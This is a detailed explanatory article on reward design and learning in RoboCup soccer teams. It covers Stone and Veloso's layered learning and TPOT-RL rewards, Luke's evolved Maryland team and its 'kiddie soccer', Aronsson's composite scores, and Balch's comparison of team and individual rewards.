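Stone tested this in full games against a team that put all its outfield players in the centre and on the right, which left some receivers much freer than others. Over 34 five-minute games, a team that used the tree won 19 and lost 9, while a team that chose receivers at random won 14 and lost 12. Both of these teams also followed a hand-written rule that when an opponent was close, the player considered only passes it could make at once and, if there were none, kicked the ball away instead of dribbling. Without this rule, the team with the tree won 13 games and lost 16, a worse record than random choice with the rule. The samples are small, but they suggest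 that acting in time mattered at least as much as judging passes well.

### What a label prevents and what it leaves out

Interception and pass evaluation both used supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to examples with known outcomes, rather than reinforcement learning. A robot rewarded for every action near the goal may earn more by waiting there than by scoring. In the interception drill, however, each shot produced only one label, so a defender could not make one save count twice by staying near the ball or touching it several times.

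The defender also turned at random while it collected examples, rather than trying to increase a score, and Stone's program kept the turns that led to saves. A trick that earned credit without stopping the shot could not have become more common. A learner can still pick up bad habits if the labels count the wrong thing as success or if an attempt succeeds by luck, but it gains little by lingering when the program judges each short attempt only once.

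The drawback is that a player learns nothing about what the label leaves out. A save counted the same whether the defender reached the ball early or only just in time. This mattered at the trial event in Osaka in 1996, where the Carnegie Mellon team sent one player at a time slowly towards the ball and lost 13–1 and 9–1 to the two best teams, which sent several players quickly. Stone wrote that the trained network was good at blocking the ball but that its training had given it "no incentive" to get there fast. The group later worked on faster interception and sometimes sent more than one player.

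The labels for passes left out even more, recording only whether the receiver got the ball and moved it forward a little. Stone and Veloso noted that the pass most likely to succeed is not, in general, the best one strategically. Stone's thesis gives the example of a player for whom the tree predicts that every forward pass will fail, while two backward passes look safe. A backward pass probably loses the ball one move later if the receiver tends to pass to a well-marked teammate, but it may start an attack if the receiver usually finds a free player upfield. If the opponents are poor at intercepting, the player should perhaps ignore the prediction and pass forward, because the tree's predictions are based on the interception skill of the opponents in the training drill.

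Stone and Veloso trained the third layer, pass selection, with a reward collected in full games, because the best pass depends on what the other players do next. More examples from the drill would not have captured this. The tree's predictions supplied the layer's inputs and limited its choices.

### The competition record

The Carnegie Mellon teams, called CMUnited, reached the semi-finals of the simulation league in 1997, in a field of 29, and won the championship in 1998 against 33 other teams and in 1999 against 36. In 1998 they won all eight games and scored 66 goals without conceding any. Stone and Veloso offered these results as "supporting evidence, rather than proof" that layered learning works, since it is impossible to tell from a match which part of a team decided it. They also credited the players' hand-written low-level skills and the system the players used to organise themselves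 into flexible positions.

The winning teams used less of layered learning than their record might suggest. According to Stone, the 1997 team used learned interception and pass evaluation, but the 1998 champions kept only the pass evaluation. No team up to 1998 used the learned pass selection in competition, because it needed more practice against a given opponent than a tournament allows.

Other results also depended on factors other than learning. CMUnited lost its 1997 semi-final 6–0 to AT Humboldt, a Berlin team whose players had found a way to kick the ball far harder than anyone else. The server did not yet limit the ball's speed. The group also entered a second team in 1997, identical except that its players kept rigid positions and had no set plays. The main team beat it 6–0, which is some evidence for the flexible positions, but the group entered no matching team without the learned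 skills.

Stone and Veloso argued that soccer was too complex to learn in one piece. As evidence, they cited two teams evolved by genetic programming, Luke's in 1997 and Darwin United in 1998, which were both eliminated early. These teams differed from CMUnited in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layering.

### A division chosen by hand

Layered learning requires the task to be divided into skills in advance, which Stone and Veloso named as one of the method's main limitations. The designer chooses the skills, the order in which the players learn them, and the algorithm for each. Finding a good division automatically was still an open problem. Stone and Veloso's three layers covered only a player that was going for the ball or had it, and left out dribbling. The other players followed hand-written rules about where to stand.

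Errors may also pass from one layer to the next, so when a team plays badly, it is hard to tell which layer is responsible. Stone pointed out that a higher layer can sometimes compensate for errors in a lower one. For example, receivers in the passing drill used the learned interception skill, so the tree could learn which passes they tended to miss and rate those lower. He tested each new layer by comparing players with and without it, but did not properly study how errors spread, leaving that for later work.

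### Later systems built from separate skills

In the original method, a lower layer stayed fixed once the next began to learn. MacAlpine and Stone (2018), in *Overlapping layered learning*, relaxed this restriction for a University of Texas at Austin team in RoboCup's 3D simulation league. The players learned some skills independently, then learned to combine them by further training where one skill leads into another. The team had 19 learned behaviours, more than three times as many as any earlier layered system that MacAlpine and Stone knew of. It won the 2014 championship, scoring 52 goals and conceding none.

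Learning one part of the game at a time remained common. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) observed that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in RoboCup had been for specific components, often combined with hand-designed components or strategies.

The team that Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* is an example on real robots. It won the 2024 Challenge Shield, the less competitive division of the Standard Platform League, in which every team uses the same humanoid robot. It had four behaviours, each with its own reward:

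| Behaviour | When a robot used it | What the training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ball duel | An opponent was within half a metre of the ball | Approaching the ball, moving it towards the goal, scoring |
| Midfield | No other rule applied | Moving the ball towards the goal, scoring |
| Near goal | The robot was close to a ball in the opponents' goal box | Scoring, with a penalty for moving the ball too far from the goal and some extra guiding rewards |
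| Positioning | A teammate was closer to the ball | Moving to an assigned position, keeping the ball in view, avoiding opponents |

Hand-written rules switched between these behaviours. In tests on real robots against a weakened defender and goalkeeper, the full set scored in six attempts out of ten. Without the midfield behaviour the robot never scored, and without one of the other two attacking behaviours it scored three or four times, though with only ten attempts each, only the drop to zero is clear. Unlike the labels in Stone's drills, these rewards accumulate during an attempt and include rewards for intermediate events, so the method itself no longer prevents the robot from lingering to collect more reward. Labiosa and colleagues report no such problem. Near the goal, the robot learned to bump the ball in with small sideways steps, which they found more efficient than kicking it. Like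 Stone and Veloso, they listed the hand-coded division into behaviours as a limitation.

More recent teams have also kept hand-designed control above the learned skills. The system in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses a branching set of rules to choose one robot as the attacker, and switches to that robot's learned soccer skill only when the ball is close and the space in front is clear. Control returns to the rules when the ball moves out of range or a time limit runs out.

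B-Human, a team from Bremen, won every soccer event it entered in 2026. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) report in *B-Human '26* that its humanoid robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning, while people wrote the rules for tactics, positions and passing. These rules address the problem that Stone's labels left open. For each teammate, the robot multiplies the estimated chance that a pass will arrive by the estimated chance that the receiver will then score. A pass with a 90% chance of reaching a teammate who has a 10% chance of scoring is worth 0.09, half as much as a pass with a 60% chance of reaching one who has a 30% chance. The robot passes only if the highest of these values exceeds its own chance of scoring directly.

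## A reward for moving the ball upfield: how Stone and Veloso's players learned to pass

Stone and Veloso wanted their simulated players to learn the value of a pass from matches, rather than from a formula like the one B-Human's programmers wrote. Their method was team-partitioned, opaque-transition reinforcement learning (TPOT-RL), the third layer of their layered learning system. Players received a reward for goals and, when no goal came, a smaller one based on how far the ball moved upfield in the 30 seconds after a kick.

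### Learning without seeing what follows a pass

Q-learning updates the value of an action using the value of the state that follows it. Asada's robot, alone on the field, could identify that state from its next camera image, but a player who passes the ball leaves the next decision to another player. The passer often can't tell when a teammate is able to kick. Stone and Veloso point out that even when the passer sees a teammate beside the ball, it doesn't know how promising that teammate's options are. They called such a setting "opaque-transition" because a player cannot follow its team from one state to the next and so has no next-state value to use in the update.

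TPOT-RL leaves that value out. After a kick, the player watches the ball for up to 30 seconds, turns what it saw into a single reward $r$, and moves its estimate for that kick towards $r$:

$$Q(v,a) \leftarrow Q(v,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(v,a)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the kick and $v$ is a very short description of the situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.02, so each new reward makes up 2% of the updated estimate and loses half its weight after about 34 more tries of the same kick. The low rate reduces the effect of luck. Gradually forgetting old rewards is useful because all the players learn at once, and rewards from early games, when teammates kicked at random, are poor predictors of rewards in later games.

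TPOT-RL's estimate for a kick approaches the average of recent rewards for that kick, not the sum of all the rewards that follow it. A player therefore can't raise the estimate by collecting many small rewards in a row. In this respect the estimates resemble the labels in Stone's drills.

### Eight kicks and 88 estimates

"Team-partitioned" means each player learns only for its own position in the formation, and it keeps that position throughout training. When a player has the ball, it chooses among eight kicks aimed at fixed points: the two goals, the four corners and the two ends of the halfway line.

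The pass-evaluation tree from the layer below rates each kick as if a teammate stood at the target. Stone set a cut-off of 0.734 on the tree's confidence, which split the kicks about evenly into likely successes and likely failures. The player considers only the likely successes, so it needs just one estimate per kick. Across its 11 positions, the team learns 88 estimates.

The players received too few rewards to learn many more than 88 estimates. In one training run of 160 ten-minute games, each player received 1,490 rewards on average, or 9.3 per game, and the whole team received about 16,400. Keeping a separate estimate for every combination of the tree's eight predictions would have required $2^8 \times 8 \times 11 = 22{,}528$ estimates, more than one for each reward. Stone and Veloso avoided this by assuming that the value of a kick depends only on the prediction for that kick. With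 88 estimates, there were about 186 rewards for each.

Stone acknowledged that the filter can remove the best kick. As long as some other kick passes the filter, a player never tries one that the tree rejects, so it can't learn that its current opponents would have let the ball through.

### The reward

A player settles the reward for a kick when the ball goes out of play, when the ball comes back to that player, or when 30 seconds have passed, whichever happens soonest. If the ball goes out of play, the reward starts from a base value, $r_0$:

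| How the ball went out of play | Base value |
|---|---|
| Goal for the player's team | 100 |
| Corner kick for the player's team | 25 |
| Kick-in for the player's team | 1 at its own end, rising to 25 at the opponents' end |
| Goal kick for the player's team | 10 |
| Goal kick for the opponents | −10 |
| Kick-in for the opponents | −1 at their own end, falling to −25 at the player's end |
| Corner kick for the opponents | −25 |
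| Goal for the opponents | −100 |

A kick-in is the soccer server's version of a throw-in. The player then divides the base value by a number that grows with $t_0$, the seconds between the kick and the ball going out:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{1 + (\phi - 1)\,t_0/30}$$

Stone and Veloso set $\phi$ to 10, so the divisor rises from 1 to 10 over the 30 seconds. It acts as a discount factor and shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so a kick that leads to an opponents' goal 30 seconds later receives a reward of $-10$ instead of $-100$.

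The rule also divides the credit for a goal among the players. If a defender passes 12 seconds before the goal, a midfielder passes 5 seconds before it, and a forward shoots 1 second before it, they receive 21.7, 40 and 76.9 respectively, while a teammate who stood idle receives nothing. If the forward had also started the move with a pass, that pass would earn no credit for the goal, because a player settles the reward for a kick as soon as the ball returns to it.

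When the ball returns or the 30 seconds run out, the reward depends on the ball's average position along the length of the field, $x_{avg}$. The player compares this with the ball's position at the kick, $x_t$:

$$r = \begin{cases} \phi\,\dfrac{x_{avg} - x_t}{x_{opp} - x_t} & \text{if } x_{avg} > x_t \\[2ex] -\phi\,\dfrac{x_t - x_{avg}}{x_t - x_{own}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{opp}$ and $x_{own}$ are the positions of the opponents' goal and the player's own. If the ball advances on average by half the remaining distance to the opponents' goal, the player receives 5. The player samples the ball's position at regular intervals and leaves out the moments when it doesn't know where the ball is. It can't miss a goal or a ball out of play, because the simulated referee announces both.

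Because the formula measures the ball's movement as a share of the remaining distance to the goal, the reward for moving it ten units depends on where the player is. On a field 105 units long, a defender 20 units from its own goal gains 1.2 if the ball advances by ten units on average, and loses 5 if it falls back by ten. A forward 20 units from the opponents' goal gains 5 if the ball advances by ten and loses 1.2 if it falls back by ten. The reward therefore favours caution in defence and risk in attack, as most soccer coaches would.

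### How a backward pass can earn credit

If the reward depended only on where a pass went, every backward pass would incur a penalty. The average over 30 seconds also includes what the team does next. Suppose that a player on the halfway line passes 15 units back. The receiver keeps the ball there for 6 seconds and then finds a winger 30 units inside the opponents' half, where the ball stays for the other 24. Ignoring the time that the ball spends travelling, its average position is

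$$\frac{6 \times (-15) + 24 \times 30}{30} = 21$$

units ahead of the halfway line. The opponents' goal is 52.5 units away, so the backward pass earns $10 \times 21/52.5 = 4$. Now suppose that the player instead passes 20 units forward, but the opponents win the ball after 6 seconds and keep it 20 units inside the player's own half. The average position is 12 units behind the halfway line, and the forward pass costs the player 2.3.

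The average also favours moves that get the ball forward early and keep it there. If only the ball's position after 30 seconds counted, a team could lose ground for most of that time and still collect a reward for one long kick at the end.

However, the reward does not depend on which team has the ball. A long kick into the opponents' corner that gives the ball away still earns a good reward if the opponents need most of the 30 seconds to bring it back. The tree limits this by filtering out kicks that an opponent is likely to intercept. Stone and Veloso did not report whether their players learned to make such kicks when they played without the filter.

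### Whether a goal always pays more

Stone and Veloso used $\phi$ in both formulas so that intermediate rewards could not outweigh goals. Advancing the ball can earn at most 10, and only if the ball stays level with the opponents' goal for the whole period. A goal earns 25 after 10 seconds and 10 after 30 seconds, so advancing the ball can never earn more than a goal scored within the 30 seconds.

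The rewards for winning a corner have no such limit:

| Seconds after the kick | Reward for a goal | Reward for winning a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

A corner won after 1 second earns slightly more than a goal scored after 15. In general, a corner won after $s$ seconds earns more than any goal that takes longer than $10 + 4s$ seconds, so only corners won in the first 5 seconds can earn more than a goal scored within the time limit. A kick-in close to the opponents' end line earns almost as much as a corner, so it can also earn more than a slow goal. This probably does little harm, because such corners and kick-ins leave the team with the ball near the goal. Still, Stone and Veloso's safeguard is weaker than the ranked list of rewards that Darwin United used to make goals dominate.

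Kicks have uncertain outcomes, so a player's choice depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose that one kick reliably earns 5 for advancing the ball, while another has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a goal 10 seconds later, which earns 25, and otherwise earns nothing. The second kick is worth 2.5 on average, so the player learns to prefer the first. The two would be equal if the goal came one time in five. Whether such a goal should be worth five times as much as advancing the ball depends on how often an advance leads to a goal later, and Stone and Veloso set the numbers by judgement.

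### Mataric's progress estimators

Stone and Veloso likened their reward to the progress estimators in Mataric's *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, a 1994 report on groups of up to four robots that learned to collect pucks and carry them home. A progress estimator rewards a robot for measurable progress while it is still working towards a goal. A robot with a puck gained reward for getting nearer home and lost some for moving away, and if it made too little progress it switched to another behaviour. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), Mataric called these estimators "partial internal critics" and argued that they also make a robot less sensitive to occasional errors and to rewards earned by luck. Stone and Veloso's players likewise gained or lost reward according to the direction of movement, but unlike the puck collectors, they faced opponents. Mataric's robots also added up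 their rewards over time, while the soccer players averaged theirs.

### Training and test matches

The players began with every estimate at zero and kicked at random. The share of random kicks fell to 50% by game 40, 10% by game 80 and 1% from game 120 onwards. Training lasted 160 games, or almost 27 hours of play, and running two complete teams at full speed on the soccer server took at least two computers. The team did worse when Stone halved the training, but training beyond 160 games made no significant difference.

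In the easiest test, the opponents had the same skills but kicked in random directions. Over the 160 games, the learning team scored far more goals, although its players did not use the tree's predictions and knew only their own positions. This is a weak test, since a team that simply preferred to kick forward would probably beat random kicking too.

Stone and Veloso also wrote a more purposeful opponent by hand. All its players stood on one side of the field, passed the ball up that side to their forwards and shot. Every five minutes the team changed sides, so a learner had to notice which side was free. After training against this opponent, the learners played 40 test games with different information about each kick:

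| Information about each kick | Learners' goals | Opponents' goals |
|---|---|---|
| The tree's prediction, with likely failures removed | 172 | 113 |
| None | 127 | 139 |
| Random labels, with "failures" removed | 60 | 167 |

The tree also helped, though less, when it only informed the estimates and didn't filter out any kicks. A hand-written rating of passes, based on one from the group's real robots, helped less than the tree.

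The reward was the same in all these runs, so the differences come from the information and the filter. Without the tree's predictions, a player had one fixed estimate for each kick and could not adapt when the opponents changed sides. With random labels, it lost good kicks at random. However, each score comes from a single training run, so luck in training may account for part of the gap. The opponent also suited the tree unusually well because it left half the field empty, which few teams do.

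Stone and Veloso checked what the most successful team had learned by counting its kicks. When the tree rated kicks towards the opponents' end as likely successes, the players chose them 64.6% of the time (6,437 of 9,967 cases). Three of the eight kicks, or 37.5%, go in that direction. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the filter had removed 39.6% of all options and may have removed more in some directions than in others. The players were rewarded directly for moving the ball forward, so the count mainly confirms that they responded to the reward. It can't show that kicking forward so often was the best way to score.

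### Comparing the reward with one for goals alone

In their paper, Stone and Veloso wrote that they had created one reward function without exploring alternatives. Stone's thesis, however, compares it with a reward for goals alone. In this test, the opponents stayed on the same side of the field throughout each match, and the learners played without the tree. With the full reward, the learning team won its 40 test games by a total of 259–124. With the goals-only reward, it also outscored the opponents, but by considerably less. Stone concluded that the intermediate rewards were "a key component" of TPOT-RL's success.

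The result suggests this, but it comes from one training run with each reward, and the two rewards also treated goals differently. In the goals-only version, a goal $t$ time steps after a kick earned $100/t$. A goal after 10 seconds was worth a tenth as much as one after 1 second, compared with about a third as much under the full reward. The goals-only reward therefore gave players little credit for early passes in a slow attack, even when the attack ended in a goal. A cleaner test would have kept the same time scale for goals and removed only the other rewards.

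The full reward combined terms for corners, kick-ins, goal kicks and the ball's advance. Stone did not test these separately, so it is unknown how much the reward for moving the ball upfield contributed on its own. He also did not compare the ball's average position with a simpler measure, such as its final position.

Goals were also fairly common in this test. The two teams scored 383 in 40 games, nearly one a minute, which helps explain why the players could learn from goals alone. Their task was also much smaller than learning soccer from scratch, because they could already intercept and kick the ball and only had to choose among eight directions. A team that defended its whole field would have conceded fewer goals, so intermediate rewards might have made a larger difference.

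In *TPOT-RL Applied to Network Routing* (2000), Stone used the method on a task in which final results come often. Each node in a simulated computer network chooses which link to send a data packet along. It can't follow the packet after that, much as a player can't follow what its team does after a pass. But most packets arrive, and the nodes then learn how long the journey took. In the version in Stone's thesis, the nodes learned almost entirely from these travel times, which they tried to keep low. The only intermediate signal was a penalty when a packet returned to a node that had already forwarded it. Under a steady traffic pattern, packets arrived sooner on average than with a hand-written routing policy or an earlier learning method, because the nodes sent some of them along longer but less crowded routes.

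## The Maryland team of 1997: credit for possession and passes, and players who all chased the ball

Stone's players did better with intermediate rewards than with a reward for goals alone. Sean Luke and a group of undergraduates at the University of Maryland came to the opposite conclusion when they bred a team for RoboCup-97 by genetic programming. Their first fitness function gave credit for possession, passes and the position of the ball as well as for goals. The populations settled on what Luke called "kiddie-soccer", in which every player ran after the ball and kicked it at the goal. The group then scored teams only by goal difference, and its players eventually learned to defend, spread out and pass.

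### Breeding whole teams

The group selected whole teams, not individual players. Teammates stayed together through matches and breeding, so the group never had to divide the credit for a win among them. Each player used one program for moving and another for kicking, so eleven different players would have needed 22 programs. The group doubted that it could evolve so many in time, so it tried two smaller designs in separate runs. In homogeneous teams, all eleven players shared one pair of programs. In the other design, six squads of one or two players each had their own pair, for a total of 12 programs. Crossover often swapped whole programs between two teams, instead of branches of programs, so that the teams effectively traded players. The group hoped that this would spread good strategies faster.

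To score a team, the group also needed opponents, so it had teams from the same population play each other. That way the opposition improved along with the learners. The group decided against hand-written opponents because the population might learn to beat only those, and because it is hard to make them more difficult at the right pace. The final run had 128 teams. The group paired them at random and had each pair play once, which took 64 games per generation. A knockout tournament would have taken 127, and a full round of matches 8,128. The group also shortened the games from ten minutes to between 20 seconds and one minute, and ran up to 32 of them at a time on a supercomputer.

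One short game against a random opponent is a noisy test, because a mediocre team may beat a helpless one by 20 goals while a good team beats another good one by a single goal. To choose each parent, the group's software drew seven teams at random and took the one with the best score, so luck in the pairings could decide which teams bred. Small populations also tend to become uniform quickly, so the group used mutation for 30% of the breeding.

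### Ready-made skills

A hand-written rule determined which of a player's two programs ran. When the player could see the ball, the kicking program ran if the ball was within reach, and the moving program ran if it wasn't. When the player couldn't see the ball, it turned until it could. Other hand-written software converted the server's readings into positions on the field and estimated where everyone was between readings.

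Luke wanted to build the players from general, low-level functions, so that the group could say it had not favoured any strategy. But early tests suggested that this was unlikely to work, so the group wrote functions with soccer knowledge built in. One sent a player to intercept the ball, another to a point between the ball and the player's own goal, and another away from teammates. Others made the player shoot at the goal or pass to the teammate furthest upfield. Charles Hohn, one of the students, separately evolved formulas for the chance that a pass or shot would succeed, using trials with an opponent in various positions. The players' programs could use these formulas to pass or shoot only when the chance was high enough.

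### From a composite score to goal difference

The first fitness function combined the number of goals and successful passes, time in possession, the average position of the ball and other factors. Luke does not give their weights. In the early runs, whole populations converged on very poor play, and the main problem was kiddie soccer and similar strategies.

A composite score can favour the worse team. Suppose a team gets 10 points for each goal and 1 point for each second in possession. In a one-minute game, a team that crowds around the ball keeps it for 45 seconds but loses 2–0. It gets 45 points, while the winner gets 35. Goal difference would rank them correctly.

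The switch may also have introduced a reward for defending. Goal difference rewards a team for every goal it prevents, whereas Luke describes the goal component of the first function only as the "number of goals". If that meant goals scored, the old function gave no direct credit for defending, and the improvement could have come from counting goals conceded rather than from dropping the credit for possession and passes.

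### How play developed

The first random teams had players that wandered, spun in place, stared at the ball or chased their own teammates. In one early match, a team whose players all moved away from the ball played a team whose players all moved away from their opponents. A few teams had players that happened to run to the ball and shoot, and these teams ran up enormous scores against helpless opponents.

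Teams then began to play kiddie soccer, with all the players chasing the ball. After several generations, some players began to stay near their own goal when they were far from the ball. Most of their teammates still crowded around it, but these few defenders were enough to stop the long shots that had produced the early scores. Eventually teams spread across the field and passed when appropriate instead of always kicking straight at the goal.

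Players with identical programs could do this because each had its own starting position, which the programs called its home, and each saw a different situation. For example, a program could combine the available functions into the rule "if a teammate is closer to the ball, go home; otherwise go to the ball". When all eleven players follow this rule, only the nearest one chases the ball, so they no longer crowd around it. Luke describes the homogeneous teams as using home positions, nearby teammates and the position of the ball in roughly this way. Some squad-based teams seemed to be developing separate attackers and defenders, but they had not caught up with the homogeneous teams by the competition.

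The final run lasted 40 generations. The group then brought back strong teams from earlier generations and continued for another 12, to refine the best strategies instead of searching for new ones. The 52 generations, at 64 games each, come to 3,328 games, about a thirtieth of the 100,000 that Luke's earlier experiments had suggested. Played one after another at a minute each, these games would take less than three days, but Luke writes that the final run took several months. He does not explain the difference.

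### Whether the composite score caused the crowding

Luke gives two explanations for kiddie soccer. He says he simplified the fitness function mainly because teams tended to converge on kiddie soccer, and reports that the population moved beyond it after the change. But he also writes that it became dominant because early teams could hardly defend. Eleven players who chase the ball leave their own goal empty, which does them little harm against opponents who wander or spin. Crowding therefore worked under the simpler score, goal difference, too, at least at first. That score may have helped teams move on from crowding once defence began to appear, but it did not remove the original incentive.

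The way the Maryland players crowded also points to weak defence. Players exploiting the credit for passes or possession would have had reason to keep the ball among themselves, but these players kicked it at the goal, which makes sense against a team that leaves its goal open. The credit for the ball's position may have encouraged the same kicks, and we can't separate the two effects without knowing the weights. Sharing one program among all eleven players may also have contributed to the crowding, because the simplest program that sends one player to the ball sends them all.

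The group never made a controlled comparison of the two scores, because its one long final run used goal difference and it had no matching run with the composite score. It had also tried other functions before the final runs, and some early experiments had tested individual players instead of whole teams. Luke remarks that many populations would not escape kiddie soccer without "careful tuning", so the group probably adjusted more than the score. He calls his observations of how play developed "admittedly anecdotal". Tucker Balch's simulated players also crowded around the ball under one reward, but he tested a second reward on the same task.

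In *Genetic Programming of Multi-agent System in the RoboCup Domain* (2003), a master's thesis at the Lund Institute of Technology, Aronsson evolved teams of eight players plus a hand-written goalkeeper and used a composite score throughout. In his first experiment, each player had its own program and earned points for wins, goals, shots, kicks and passes, with a deduction for goals conceded. After about 15 generations, most players chased the ball and kicked it towards the goal or passed it, but in later generations some stayed back to block the goal. So a composite score does not always trap a population in kiddie soccer, although the deduction for goals conceded may have helped here.

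In his second experiment, Aronsson bred attackers, midfielders and defenders in separate populations of 32, each with its own score. Within five to ten generations, the players had found a way to earn points that involved little scoring. In Aronsson's words, they "surrounded the ball and passed it around". The top-ranked attacker of the fifth generation always passed when it had the ball, unless a hand-written rule saw a good chance to shoot. The points it earned for kicks, passes and goals show why it ranked so high:

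| Event | Average per match | Points for each | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 211 | 50 | 10,550 |
| Pass | 149 | 100 | 14,900 |
| Goal | 0.3 | 500 | 150 |

A goal was worth ten kicks, but kicks were about 700 times as common, so goals made up less than 1% of these points. By generation 55, the top-ranked attacker had shrunk to two instructions: run to the ball and pass it. In 32 matches against teams from the first experiment, the second experiment's teams won 9, lost 18 and drew 5.

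Aronsson attributed the early convergence largely to the very small populations, and the two experiments differed in team design as well as scoring, so they don't isolate the effect of the score either. But his players did exactly what earned them the most points, so a causal link is easier to believe than at Maryland, where the players were at least trying to score goals.

### Why goals were not rare

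Luke found that scores in early games were very high and varied widely, though many of these games might have been expected to end 0–0. The hand-written functions were the main reason for the high scores. A Maryland team could score with little more than the function for reaching the ball in its moving program and the function for shooting in its kicking program, whereas Asada's robot needed a long run of correct movements.

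A rough calculation shows how likely that was. Luke lists six moving functions and three kicking functions that need no further input. If each program were just one of these functions, picked at random, one homogeneous team in 18 would run to the ball and shoot. A population of 128 would contain about seven such teams from the start. Most random programs were probably more complicated, so the true figure may have been quite different, but the first goals clearly came early. Scoring was also easier because the 1997 simulator had no goalkeepers.

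The group had therefore built into the players' actions much of the guidance that other designers put into intermediate rewards. A single function took a player to the ball, so nobody had to reward the player for approaching it. The success of goal difference at Maryland is little evidence of how it would work for players who start with only turns, dashes and kicks. Andre and Teller (1999) took on that problem a year later in *Evolving Team Darwin United*.

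Goals also became less frequent as teams learned to defend. A draw gives both teams the same score, however differently they played, so goal difference probably became less informative as the population improved. Luke does not report how many of the later games were drawn.

### The result in Nagoya

Just before the competition, the group held a tournament among its twenty best teams and entered the winner, a homogeneous team. Luke, Hohn and colleagues had been happy just to enter a working team. Their team beat the University of British Columbia 5–2 and Toyohashi University of Science and Technology 17–0, both of which had hand-written players. It then lost 6–1 to the University of Tokyo and was eliminated by a 16–4 loss to the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

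The two wins were an achievement for programs that had evolved their own strategy, but Toyohashi was a weak opponent that lost all three of its games without scoring. Maryland conceded 22 goals in its two defeats, so the defence that had ended kiddie soccer in the population was probably still poor against strong opponents. The competition could not show whether a different fitness function would have done better, because the group entered no team bred with the composite score.

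RoboCup gave Luke its Scientific Challenge Award for demonstrating the usefulness of evolution in the simulator league. The organisers meant this prize to be as prestigious as the championship.

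## Balch's simulated teams: rewarding the whole team or only the robot nearest the ball

In the same year as the Maryland team, Tucker Balch of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared two rewards in a controlled experiment, which Luke's group had not done. In *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*, he trained simulated teams that differed only in which robots received the reward for a goal. All four robots became forwards and crowded around the ball when only the robot closest to it received the reward, but some stayed back to defend when the whole team did.

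### Four robots with three behaviours

Balch wanted to know why members of a group specialise, as ants and office workers do, and whether identical robots would take up different roles if nobody assigned those roles. Balch's workshop paper *Learning Roles* sets out the simplified soccer rules. Each team had four robots, which moved the ball by bumping into it. The ball bounced off the sidelines, and each goal was as wide as the field, so the ball was less likely to get stuck in a corner. After a goal, the ball went straight back to the centre and play continued. A game ended when the two teams had scored a combined ten goals.

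The robots did not have to learn how to move. Balch gave them three ready-made behaviours:

- **Move to the ball:** the robot drives straight at the ball and knocks it away.
- **Get behind the ball:** the robot goes to a point between the ball and its own goal, without touching the ball on the way.
- **Stay back:** the robot goes to the back third of the field, with some pull towards the ball.

To choose among them, a robot considered only whether it was behind the ball, meaning on the side nearer its own goal. Its Q-learning table therefore held just six numbers, for two situations and three behaviours. There were $3^2 = 9$ possible policies, and three of them matter here:

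| Role | In front of the ball | Behind the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Get behind it | Move to it |
| Goalkeeper | Get behind it | Stay back |
| Mid-back | Get behind it | Get behind it |

The opponents were always the same hand-coded team of three forwards and a goalkeeper, built from the same behaviours as the learning team. Any difference in results between the two sides therefore came from the policies the learners had chosen.

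### Two ways to reward a goal

Under the team reward, every robot on the team received the same number at each time step $t$:

$$R_{team}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the team scores} \\ -1 & \text{if the opponents score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Over a game this adds up to the goal difference, which was also the final fitness function at Maryland. Under the individual reward, only one robot on the team gained or lost anything from each goal:

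$$R_{ind}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if this robot is closest to the ball when its team scores} \\ -1 & \text{if this robot is closest to the ball when the opponents score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The individual rewards of all four robots again add up to the goal difference. Robots that tried to maximise this total would have the same objective as the team-rewarded robots, but each robot learned only from its own share.

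### Four forwards, or a team with roles

Balch ran ten trials with each reward. In each trial the robots started with every estimate at zero and played 100 games, keeping what they had learned from one game to the next.

| | Team reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Won 6–4 | Lost 4–6 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Robots' final roles | One forward, with one or two mid-backs and one or two goalkeepers | Four forwards |
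| Trials with these roles | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The scores are averages over all the games, including the early ones, when the robots had learned little. The split in roles is very unlikely to be luck. If the reward had no effect on whether a team became uniform, the chance that all ten uniform teams had been trained with the same reward would be about 1 in 92,000.

The four forwards bunched together as they moved towards the ball, much like the kiddie-soccer teams at Maryland. The hand-coded opponents differed only in having a goalkeeper in place of the fourth forward, which probably accounts for most of the 4–6 deficit. The team-rewarded robots kept only one forward, which suggests that Balch's hand-coded team had too many.

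To compare how varied the teams were, Balch used a measure that he called social entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the robots that follow policy $i$. Four forwards score 0. A team with two robots in one role and one in each of two others scores 1.5, as all the team-rewarded teams did. The maximum for four robots is 2, when no two of them have the same policy.

In some of the teams rewarded as a whole, one robot was still switching between goalkeeper and mid-back at the end. Both roles are defensive, so the choice may have made little difference to the score, and small runs of luck could have changed which one the robot chose.

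### What a defender earns

Balch suspected before reporting any results that the individual reward would discourage defending. A robot that stays near its own goal is often closest to the ball when the opponents score, but hardly ever when its own team does. It loses a point for each shot it fails to stop and gains nothing for the shots it stops.

Balch's two average scores can illustrate this with rough numbers. Suppose a team wins 6–4 when one particular robot defends and loses 4–6 when that robot joins the attack. Suppose also that, as a defender, the robot is closest to the ball for three of the four goals conceded and none of the six scored, while as one of four forwards it is closest for a quarter of the goals at each end.

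| Role | Team's result | Individual reward per game | Team reward per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 6–4 | $0 - 3 = -3$ | $6 - 4 = 2$ |
| Forward | 4–6 | $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ | $4 - 6 = -2$ |

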